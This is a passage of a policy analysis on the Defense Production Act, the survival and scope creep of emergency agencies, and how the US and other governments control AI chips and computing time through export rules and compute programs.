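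Funding has grown along with the Act's uses. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since fiscal year 2020, most of it for the pandemic. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion, more than twice as much. The request included $6.8 billion for chemical supply chains, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and other munitions. It fits Niskanen's theory that bureaus try to maximize their budgets, but it also came during a war that was depleting those munitions, so it doesn't show whether budget growth or military need mattered more.

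### Reports on large AI training runs

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Act to require reports from developers. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report its plans, the results of safety tests and its measures to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

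The legal basis was Title VII, which lets the President obtain information from anyone when this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. The Commerce Department had long used this power for industrial surveys, and supporters could argue that a government can't plan for defense without knowing what an important industry can make. Critics replied that the order had little to do with buying or producing defense goods and used a power to collect information to begin regulating a technology.

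Asking for data is a modest step, and the order did not let officials stop a training run or allocate chips. But a duty to report future plans, backed by penalties, goes further than an occasional survey. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring reports every quarter, which would have made the arrangement more like permanent supervision.

The department never finished that rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The episode fits poorly with the idea that emergency powers ratchet upward, since a new president removed the duty without Congress. But the Act still contains the power Biden used, so another president could impose a similar duty just as quickly.

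### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company. He also threatened to label it a supply chain risk, which would discourage defense contractors from using its products.

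The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the military can't do without Claude and the second implies that relying on it is dangerous.

Anthropic did not give in by the deadline at the end of the month. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which the company challenged in court. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Act.

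A compulsory order would probably have relied on Title I, and it is unclear whether it would have succeeded. The rules for rated orders normally let a supplier refuse if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it sold no model without these restrictions and that they were part of its regular terms. The government could have replied that the software was the same and that Commerce may override those grounds for refusal. Title I clearly lets the Navy have its orders for copper pipe filled first. The power to make a mill produce a kind of pipe it had chosen not to sell would be much larger, even though the good and the stated purpose had not changed.

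### What H.R. 7688 would change

H.R. 7688, the bipartisan bill that a House committee approved in April 2026, would extend the Act to September 2031. Some of its provisions narrow the Act and others widen it.

As introduced in February, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would limit control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year. The President could extend this once, by up to 180 days, after telling Congress that the extension was essential for defense. The export rule for masks lasted nearly fifteen months, so a similar rule would require notice to Congress if it counted as control of the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the committee's version doesn't mention the time limit, which the committee may have removed.

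The bill would also limit these powers to national emergencies the President has declared, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The February text adds this condition to the subsection on the civilian market, though the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition on Title I's priority powers generally. Read literally, the text would not apply the condition to an ordinary rated order for missiles, or to an order aimed at one company such as Anthropic. For those orders, the main change in that version would be that they had to be "necessary" for national defense instead of "necessary or appropriate".

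The trigger may not be very strict, because a president can declare a national emergency himself and dozens of earlier declarations are still in force. Biden could have met the condition for infant formula by signing another declaration, though he would have had to state publicly that there was an emergency.

H.R. 7688 would have a mixed effect on subsidies, which account for most of the recent growth. Suppose the Pentagon wants to spend $80 million on a refinery and has no other projects for the same shortfall. Today this requires an act of Congress unless the President waives the requirement. The bill would abolish both the requirement and the waiver, and would raise the threshold for notifying Congress to $100 million. The Pentagon could then fund the refinery without a waiver, a vote or that notice.

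The bill would limit each subsidy payment to one year, with a renewal of up to 180 days. It would cap the government's stake in a company at 15%, allow share purchases only where private investors won't offer reasonable terms, and require officials to try to sell the shares when they can. These limits are useful. They would also establish that the Act allows share purchases, which is now in doubt.

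Other changes would widen the Act. Public health emergencies would become part of national defense. The fund that pays for projects could carry up to $2 billion from one year to the next, instead of $750 million. A new program could support mineral projects in NATO countries and other major allies. The President could waive regulations for critical minerals and technologies, and the bill doesn't define which ones are relevant.

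H.R. 7688 would also try to improve oversight, which has been weak. In 2009 Congress created a Defense Production Act Committee to advise the President and report on how agencies used the law. No president appointed the committee's executive director, and in 2014 Congress dropped the requirement to appoint one and limited the committee's reports to Title I. The bill would revive the position, make the committee report on subsidies too, and create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI and semiconductors.

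By 13 August no senator had introduced a companion bill. Congress then chose the short extension to December, which left the existing powers unchanged.

### Overreach or a series of choices

The growth in the Act's purposes, the regular waivers and the purchase of shares support Grabow's Cato account of steady overreach, but the history of the Act's powers over production does not. Congress dropped requisition and price control in 1953 and made it hard to revive price control by reinterpretation. The AI reporting duty and the formula orders also ended fairly quickly.

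Congress itself chose the wider definitions. It held recorded votes on energy, infrastructure and homeland security, and some members later wanted a president to use the Act more aggressively than he did. This makes the expansion difficult to describe as an agency escaping legislative control. Farber, who takes the statutory text seriously, remarks that a truly socialist president would do well to study it, because it seems to allow fairly heavy-handed control of the economy.

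Voting for a definition doesn't mean approving every later use of it. For example, Congress allowed financial incentives, and officials decided that these included making the government a company's largest shareholder. Some members objected to clean energy projects and others questioned the legal basis for buying shares, but the short renewals gave them little chance to change the law. Congress consented to these uses mostly by leaving broad language in place.

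Cato's account is therefore most convincing for uses that Congress never clearly discussed, and least convincing for the definition itself. The subsidies fall in between because they need appropriations. Members who dislike the Pentagon's $30.4 billion plan can refuse to fund it, whereas a priority rating needs no appropriation and costs the Treasury very little.

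## Counts of agency survival, government growth and sunset reviews

The Defense Production Act and the earlier cases can't show how often emergency agencies outlast their purpose, because the Act is a single statute and the cases cover only agencies that historians found worth writing about. Political scientists have tried to answer a broader version of this question by listing every federal agency of a certain kind and counting how many closed. Economists have looked for the ratchet effect in spending figures, and many American states have reviewed their agencies on a fixed timetable. These counts cover far more agencies than the case histories, but most measure survival or spending, and an agency's mandate can widen without either changing.

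### How many agencies close

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the federal bodies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the about 175 that existed in 1923, 27 (15%) had disappeared by 1973. That is roughly one closure a year for every 300 agencies.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different answer. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal bodies, to list 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory bodies, research institutes and some other types. By the end of 1997, 251 had closed. The paper gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life in total, so about one agency in 26 closed in an average year.

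Lewis also describes Kaufman's 27 closures as a share of 421 agencies, which would be only 6%. That total includes every agency alive in either 1923 or 1973. Nearly 250 of those were created after 1923 and still existed in 1973, so they could not have been among the closures.

### Why Kaufman and Lewis disagree

Much of the gap comes from Kaufman's sample. He counted only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed between those years. If a government had founded ten agencies a year from 1924 and closed each one after four years, he would have counted none of the more than 400 closures by 1973.

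Kaufman's classic study of agency durability leaves out the main American allocators of both world wars and the Korean War. The War Industries Board closed before his first date, 1923, and the War Production Board, the Office of Price Administration and the National Production Authority all opened and closed between his two dates. Kaufman also looked only at bodies inside executive departments, many of which did the core work of the state. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, note that he readily admitted his selection favored continuity.

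Kaufman and Lewis also defined death differently. Kaufman counted an organization as dead only when the boundary around its group of people disappeared. Lewis also counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff carried on with some of the old work. In 1949, for example, the National Archives was moved into another agency and given a new name and extra responsibilities. Lewis treats the renamed organization as a new agency, but Boin and his colleagues don't, because it kept the same leader, building and staff.

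Some researchers count even smaller changes. *Organizational Demography*, a reference article on this kind of research, describes treating a new name alone as the end of an organization's previous form. Its example is the Dutch air traffic control service, which the government renamed in 1998 to reflect its more international role.

These definitions can mislead anyone studying scope creep, because an agency can be counted as dead in the same year its mandate grows. The list of New Deal bodies that Boin and colleagues compiled counts the Federal Housing Administration as ending in 1965, when a new cabinet department absorbed it, although it still insures mortgages under the same name. The list counts the Soil Conservation Service as ending in 1994, when it became the Natural Resources Conservation Service and took on a broader role.

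Comparisons with business have the same problem. Glor (2013) screened 33 published studies of how often organizations die in two rounds, kept 21, and found that the American federal government had the highest average death rate, ahead of private firms. But according to a Cato Institute essay, roughly 10% of American business establishments close each year, compared with about 4% in Lewis's data. An establishment can be one branch of a chain that stays in business, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

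### Which agencies are most at risk

Lewis estimated how various conditions change an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. This rate was about two and a half times as high in wartime. Temporary agencies closed at more than three times the rate of others, and agencies that Congress created by statute closed at about half the rate of those created by executive action.

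Lewis also found that party politics had a large effect. The hazard of termination was 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. It more than tripled when one party had controlled the presidency and Congress at the agency's founding and the other party now controlled both.

His model multiplies these effects. If a permanent agency with its own statute has a 2% chance of closing each year, a temporary one without a statute would have about a 15% chance. After ten years, 82% of the first kind would still exist, but only 20% of the second. Many emergency allocators are closer to the second kind, so these figures suggest that most should close fairly quickly, as the War Industries Board did.

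Lewis attributes the wartime result to presidents rearranging agencies to mobilize, so many wartime closures may be reorganizations. For example, the Office of Production Management closed in January 1942, and government control of industry then grew rapidly under the War Production Board.

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed instead that the risk of closure starts low, rises for a while and then falls. They reasoned that politicians learn about an agency mainly from occasional failures and scandals, and because a closure is hard to undo, they wait until they are fairly sure before closing one.

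Suppose a good agency averages one scandal every ten years, a bad one averages four, and legislators initially think the two kinds are equally likely. One scandal in the first year raises the probability that the agency is bad from 50% to 75%. Legislators who want to be 85% sure before closing it will wait, and a second scandal by the end of the third year raises the probability to 87%. But if an agency has no scandals in its first ten years, the probability falls to about 5%, so an agency that gets through its early years is fairly safe from closure.

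To test this, Carpenter and Lewis removed the explicitly temporary agencies and a few others from Lewis's data, which left 398 agencies and 227 closures. The risk of closure did rise and then fall, but they are less sure when it peaked. The raw data suggest a peak at about five years. With another method, they could not distinguish a peak in year two from one in year five, and in their conclusion they give twelve years as the best estimate. Because they left out temporary agencies, the curve has little bearing on a wartime allocator, but it is more relevant to one that has become permanent.

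They also found that agencies were less likely to close when the government had a large deficit, although politicians often justify closures as saving money. They suggest that severance pay, reorganization and winning over opponents make closures expensive in the short run. The link between deficits and fewer closures weakened when they accounted for the number of new agencies created each year, and in one of their three main models was no longer statistically significant.

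### Designing agencies to last

Legislators sometimes try to protect a new agency from future opponents by giving it a board or placing it outside existing departments. Boin and colleagues tested whether this works, using 63 federal organizations created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 1933 to 1936. The group is useful because all of them began during the same economic crisis, under the same president and with the same party controlling Congress. By 2007, 16 still existed, and 54% had not lasted more than twelve years.

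Having a board or commission made an organization more likely to close for about its first six and a half years and less likely after that. Being outside existing departments had the same effect, except that the change came at about five and a half years.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, because 63 cases are too few to estimate the size precisely. The model implies, for example, that having a board made an organization about thirty times as likely to close in its first year.

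Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress when 83% of the closures happened, so political opponents can't have caused most of them. Some organizations had finished their work. The eight relief organizations, which dealt with poverty and unemployment, lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest.

### Whether expanding helps an agency survive

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science until 1995, when a new Republican majority abolished it. Carpenter and Lewis say that many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. The previous Democratic majority had overlooked the expansion. In this case, scope creep contributed to the agency's closure.

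Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, tracked changes in the stated purposes of 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011. They compared each agency's entry in the Government Manual with the previous year's and counted the purposes added or removed. On 1,029 occasions an agency changed one purpose, and on 153 it changed two or more. Forty-two agencies never changed their purposes, while thirteen changed them at least twenty times.

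Agencies that changed their purposes before Congress acted faced a higher risk of closure, but leaving the purposes alone did not significantly improve an agency's chances of survival. Perhaps legislators punish agencies that act without permission, or perhaps agencies already in trouble look for new work. The study counts purposes removed as well as purposes added, so the higher risk doesn't come only from growth.

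Supporters can protect an agency even when Congress wants to close it. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (2012) compares the Office of Technology Assessment, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, all of which Congress abolished, with the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived. It attributes the endowment's survival to the active network of groups that supported it. This fits Olson's account of organized beneficiaries, though four agencies are too few to test it.

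If agencies that expand without permission are more likely to be closed, a sample of surviving agencies will include too few of them. Histories of closed agencies may overrepresent them.

### Looking for a ratchet in spending

Tests for a displacement or ratchet effect in government spending depend heavily on the dates economists compare. American federal spending was just under 10% of GDP in 1940, above 40% in 1944 and about 11% in 1948, which suggests a very small ratchet. By 1953 it was about 20%, which suggests a large one, but the Korean War had begun in 1950.

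The prewar trend matters just as much. Federal spending rose from about 3.4% of GDP in 1930 to 9.6% in 1940. At that pace it would have reached nearly 15% in 1948, well above the actual figure, so by this test the Second World War left no ratchet. But the Depression was also a crisis, and Higgs could reply that the 1930s trend already includes an earlier ratchet.

Some economic historians doubt that crises explain so much. Randall Holcombe has argued that the federal government grew substantially in the 1920s, between the First World War and the Depression. Hugh Rockoff, who co-wrote the study of the Controlled Materials Plan, argued in a 1998 essay that opinion among economists had moved toward many of the New Deal's ideas before the Depression began. If he is right, the Depression may have affected when the government adopted New Deal programs more than whether it adopted them.

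The First World War left a clearer ratchet in spending. The federal government spent about $0.7 billion in 1916, $18.5 billion in 1919 and around $3 billion a year in the mid-1920s. The mid-1920s figure was about two and a half times the 1916 level after inflation. But much of the increase was interest on war debt and payments to veterans, and the power to allocate had ended years earlier with the War Industries Board and its priority system. Spending would therefore be a misleading measure of that power.

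Higgs's objection that spending doesn't measure the scope of government power is therefore a good one. The oil controls of the 1970s show the same problem in reverse, because they took billions of dollars a year from producers but barely affected the federal budget.

### Sunset reviews in the states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states had similar laws by the early 1980s. Under these laws, a committee or an auditor usually reviews each agency's work before its expiry date. The Cato Institute essay criticizes the federal government for having no structured method of this kind.

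Early sunset reviews disappointed people who had hoped for big savings. By a much-repeated account, Colorado spent more than $200,000 on its first thirteen reviews and abolished three small boards that together cost less than $10,000 a year. The reviews would take more than twenty years to pay for themselves, not counting any improvements at the agencies that survived. Several states later repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

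Texas has kept its sunset review system. By its review commission's own count, the legislature has abolished several dozen agencies outright over about four decades and moved the work of a somewhat larger number elsewhere. In many of these cases, however, the state still did the work.

These reviews are only a rough guide to how a review of an emergency allocator would go. Many cover occupational licensing boards, such as those for barbers, that few outsiders notice. An allocator's review would probably attract more attention. The legislature could also check whether the shortage was over, whereas the case for licensing barbers changes little from year to year.

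### Expiry dates in federal law

Eleven of the 63 New Deal organizations had a sunset clause, and Boin and colleagues found that the clauses had no statistically significant effect on how long the organizations lasted. They suggest that an expiry date might even protect an agency, because opponents won't bother to attack one that seems certain to close and its staff have a strong reason to prove themselves useful before the date arrives.

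But the study can't rule out a large effect. Its best estimate is that a sunset clause made closure about 1.7 times as likely in a given year, with the usual margin of error running from 0.7 to 4 times. In Lewis's much larger sample, temporary agencies closed at more than three times the rate of others, which is within that range. However, those agencies were designed for a limited task, and their work may have ended whether or not the law set a date.

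The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that an expiry date is most useful when legislators know little about a new problem, because it lets them decide again once they know more. Legislators are in that position in most emergencies. But each renewal takes up legislative time, and it helps only if someone reviews the evidence. Congress's many short extensions of the Defense Production Act show how easily it can renew a law without such a review.

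### Counting powers instead of agencies

Cases from the earlier sections show how far survival and scope can come apart.

| Body | In a survival count | What happened to its controls |
|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board | Closed 1919 | Mostly ended within weeks of the armistice |
| Office of Production Management | Closed 1942 | Passed to a stronger successor |
| Combined Production and Resources Board | Closed 1945 | Commodity committees took over allocation |
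| National Production Authority | Closed 1953 | Continued in a narrower form |
| Federal Energy Administration | Closed 1977 | Oil controls continued until 1981 |

A survival count would record five closures, but most of the controls ended promptly in only one case.

A better dataset would follow the controls themselves. For every order an allocator issued, researchers would record the good controlled, the power used, the purpose, the start and end dates, and who authorized it. The Federal Register, which has published American rules and orders since 1936, would supply much of this. Agency files could show whether officials had recorded a shortage or evasion before each order. If the agency closed, researchers would keep tracking its orders under whichever body took them over.

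Suppose a founding law lets an agency rate orders for steel and copper and allot both metals, but only for defense. The law then allows four combinations of good, power and purpose. The table shows the agency over five years.

| Year | Controls in force | Combinations | Beyond the mandate | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ratings on steel | 1 | 0 | Open |
| 2 | Ratings and allotments for both metals | 4 | 0 | Open |
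| 3 | Price ceilings on both metals added | 6 | 2 | Open |
| 4 | All copper controls dropped | 3 | 1 | Open |
| 5 | A price office keeps the ceiling on steel | 1 | 1 | Closed |

The growth in the third year is scope creep, and part of it remains after the agency has closed. In the second year the agency grew while using only powers it already had, so that growth does not count as scope creep. Researchers would also label any growth that the legislature had voted for.

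The method would need weights, because a rating on all steel affects far more of the economy than a ban on one kind of valve, yet both would count equally in a simple tally. One option is to multiply each combination by the good's share of industrial output. People might also disagree about broad wording, such as whether "essential metals" covers copper. At least two researchers should code each founding law separately and publish how often they disagreed.

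The 2016 study by Boin and colleagues shows that this kind of yearly coding is practical, but it covers only the purposes that agencies stated in their own words. It would miss an allocator that moved from ranking orders to fixing prices without changing its statement of purpose.

The shortage of cases is harder to fix. Suppose that 50% of allocators without a sunset clause expand beyond their mandate, and that a clause cuts this to 25%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about sixty agencies with a clause and sixty without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The United States has probably not had that many emergency allocators, so the dataset would have to include other countries, whose legislatures and courts work differently.

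## How governments already allocate chips and computing time

No government or international body appears to divide training compute among private AI developers. In most countries, a company that can pay for the chips and electricity can train a model of any size, though some jurisdictions impose reporting or safety duties. The closest arrangements cover only part of what an allocator would do. The United States decides which foreign buyers may have its AI chips, officials in Washington and Beijing put pressure on companies, and several governments allocate time on computers they pay for.

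The table gives the common record for the formal arrangements.

| Arrangement | Original mandate | Widest reach | Authority for growth | Main mechanism | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips (United States) | Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China (October 2022) | Country caps and model weights, on paper (2025); computing time abroad (2026) | Agency rules under a 2018 Act | Evasion | None set |
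| EuroHPC (European Union) | Supercomputers for research and industry, until 2026 (2018) | "AI factories" serving start-ups | EU regulations | Demand for AI | Moved to 2033 |
| AI Research Resource (United Kingdom) | Computing time for AI research (2023) | Projects chosen for national priorities | Ministers | Industrial policy | None set |
| NAIRR pilot (United States) | Computing time for researchers and teachers, for two years (2024) | Plans for a lasting program | Executive order, then the National Science Foundation | Continuing demand | Pilot due to give way to a longer program |
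| IndiaAI Mission (India) | Subsidized computing time, among other aims, for five years (2024) | More chips, similar purposes | Cabinet approval | Little growth in mandate to explain | Planned for 2029 |

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will consult consumers, religious organizations, AI companies and others. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it will also consider how the government could use its existing authorities to respond better to AI incidents.

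None of this gives the Force power over chips or computing time. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting the Force as a conventional regulator. The officials named alongside Clayton come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None are from the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports.

The Force's report is due around the start of February 2027. A body that advises on the government's role could recommend a bigger role for itself, as Niskanen would expect. It would be scope creep if the Force later gained influence over who gets computing power.

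### Chip controls from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022. The controls required a license to send the most advanced chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. BIS later said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

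The controls used performance limits, and Nvidia soon designed slower chips for China that fell just below them, which is another example of the boundary problem. BIS responded in October 2023 with rules that closed loopholes and covered more products and countries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). The rules also applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

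In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor, and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Mises would expect controls to spread to memory because it is an input to the chips already controlled. But the earlier controls hadn't made memory scarce. The United States extended them to stop China from building substitutes for the chips it could no longer buy.

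| Date | Goods | Countries | Powers and purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced chips, chipmaking equipment | China | Licenses, to limit China's military advantage |
| October 2023 | More chips and equipment | About 40 countries, and Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Same powers, fewer loopholes |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, more equipment | More goods made abroad | Same purpose |
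| January 2025 (not enforced) | Weights of the most advanced closed models | Worldwide | Country caps and security conditions, to limit misuse of AI |
| January 2026 | Some chips easier to export | China and Macau | Exporters must put American orders first |
| November 2026 | Computing time; model weights dropped | Five more countries | Control over who rents chips abroad |

BIS made every change in the table by rule. The underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no sunset clause, so Congress has never had to vote on whether to continue the chip controls.

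### Country quotas that never took effect

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and also required licenses for the weights of certain closed AI models. The agency now cited concerns well beyond China's armed forces, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

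Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy without limit, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country had a default cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed that accounts for numerical precision. An Nvidia H100 chip has a TPP of about 16,000, so the cap equalled roughly 50,000 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same figure, and adds that a government could double its cap by aligning its export control, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States.

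Companies certified as meeting security requirements could also exceed the national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that one certified company could install more than six times as much computing power as its whole country could otherwise import. Companies without certification would compete for the national quota, which would go to the earliest orders, as happens at a steel mill whose customers all have the same priority rating.

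American and allied cloud companies could get a single authorization to build data centers in most of the world. But according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), they had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. A company with a million chips could therefore place 250,000 outside the allied group, but only by spreading them across at least four countries, since none could take more than 70,000.

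The AI diffusion rule capped chip purchases without fixing a total supply or guaranteeing India or Poland any chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed compare it to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War, but the comparison is only partly right because the Allies were dividing a roughly known amount of shipping. The rule was still an unusually wide use of export controls. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how simple restrictions on China had turned into rules on who could import chips, how many, and where and how they could use them.

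The caps were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). As with the 2023 duty to report AI training runs, a new president stopped an expansion without needing Congress. Because the caps never took effect, nobody knows whether they would have led to smuggling or requests for exemptions.

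### Putting American buyers first

The rule that comes closest to allocation was meant to let more chips into China. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. Under the notice (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount of that product it has shipped to users in the United States.

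A company that has shipped 400,000 of a chip to American users can send up to 200,000 to China if it meets the other conditions. If it sells another 100,000 to American users, the limit rises to 250,000. BIS doesn't decide which American company gets the chips, so OpenAI and a university still compete on price and their relationship with the supplier. But American buyers as a group now have priority over Chinese ones, much as a rated order has priority over an unrated one.

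This added a purpose, since the earlier controls were not meant to ensure that Americans could get enough chips. Congress had considered a similar preference in the proposed GAIN AI Act but left it out of the annual defense law in December 2025. BIS imposed its own version a month later under the 2018 Act, without a vote or a public comment period. The control on sales to China loosened while its purposes widened, so describing the change simply as growth would be misleading.

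The condition was also a response to a real shortage, which makes it easier to defend than a preference that continues after a shortage ends. But it has no end date and no provision for lifting it once chips become plentiful.

### Computing time becomes a controlled good

After the 2023 rules, Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as demand moved there from China.

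In November 2026 BIS replaced the diffusion rule with one aimed at this trade. The new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the center provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is well below what training the largest models requires. If each chip had a capacity of 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% of it for 90 days, together they could carry out a training run of about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a tenth of the figure for GPT-4.

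The rule gives BIS influence over what happens to chips after delivery. A data center that bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks may need permission to rent them later to a Chinese AI company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters have to check who the data center's customers are and who owns those customers. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

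BIS also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that were already on the list. The agency exempted computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. It also dropped the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement and control on model weights.

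BIS extended its controls to some chip rentals by reinterpreting its 2023 rule, which covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that these words always covered chips whose main remote user was such a company, and it advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. For example, if a Chinese company rents 12,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center, BIS would say the shipment needed a license even before the new rule, because the company rents more than half of the chips. If it rented only 5,000, the old rule would not have covered the shipment on this basis, but the new one would.

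In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this is conversion followed by layering. The theory of evasion also fits well, because BIS extended the rule to the places where the activity had gone. It fits the timing less well, because the rental trade grew for several years before BIS acted, and in 2025 the agency suspended a rule that might have limited it.

There is little sign that BIS wanted more work. BIS (2026) stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which an agency trying to expand its role would have little reason to publicize. Some members of Congress also wanted the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed it, saying it closed a loophole that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

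Outsiders had little chance to object before the rule took effect on 19 November. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which lets an agency skip much of the usual process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment for 60 days, but companies must comply in the meantime.

### Security controls as bargaining tools

The government's main justification for the controls is that chips, or the use of them, would otherwise reach China through third countries. The import figures for Southeast Asia make this plausible, though they don't show how much of the computing power went to Chinese customers. Johnson also reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals involving the company Megaspeed may have reached China. This is weaker evidence because nobody has established where those chips went.

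Critics worry that officials are using export controls to gain trade concessions and revenue. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks over rare earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, which would be $1.5 billion on $10 billion of sales. Representative John Moolenaar objected that this gave the government an incentive to approve exports that would help China's AI industry.

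The January 2026 rule raises a similar question. The easier review covers only chips exported from the United States, where they must also undergo independent testing. Nvidia has most of its advanced chips made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States first to qualify. The day before the rule took effect, a presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on chips of this kind. Testing may have security value, but sending the chips through the United States also lets the government collect the tariff.

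In March 2026 a draft rule would have tied orders of more than 200,000 chips to investment in the United States. If a chip costs about $30,000, such an order is worth more than $6 billion, so only governments and very large companies would have faced the condition. Investment in American data centers doesn't make chips in other countries harder to smuggle. The administration could argue that the investment serves security by strengthening the American industry, but the same argument could justify almost any economic concession.

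The November rule's main provisions include no such investment requirement. Bargaining began before Trump, since Biden's rule would have given a country more chips partly for cooperating on clean energy. Each administration found that it could trade a badly needed license for cooperation on other matters. This differs from the earlier theories of how purposes widen because it requires only a president with several things to negotiate at once, not a shortage or an ambitious bureau.

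### Pressure without a published rule

Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it could find and exploit flaws in software. In 2026, according to press reports, the White House opposed the company's plan to let more organizations use the model, partly because computing capacity was short. If officials feared that new customers would slow the government's own work, they were acting like a claimant protecting its share of computing capacity. The dispute was over capacity to run a finished model, not to train one.

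It is unclear how much the capacity argument mattered compared with the security concerns. The White House could exert pressure without a quota or a priority rating, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year. Such pressure has no end date and no founding order against which to measure scope creep, and a rejected customer has nothing to appeal.

China may be closer to allocating the chips themselves. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had begun to intervene in how SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its output, and was giving Huawei priority. If so, other Chinese chip designers would have to wait for production capacity. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and no published order sets out the ranking, so it is unclear whether the intervention covers all of SMIC's advanced output or a few urgent orders.

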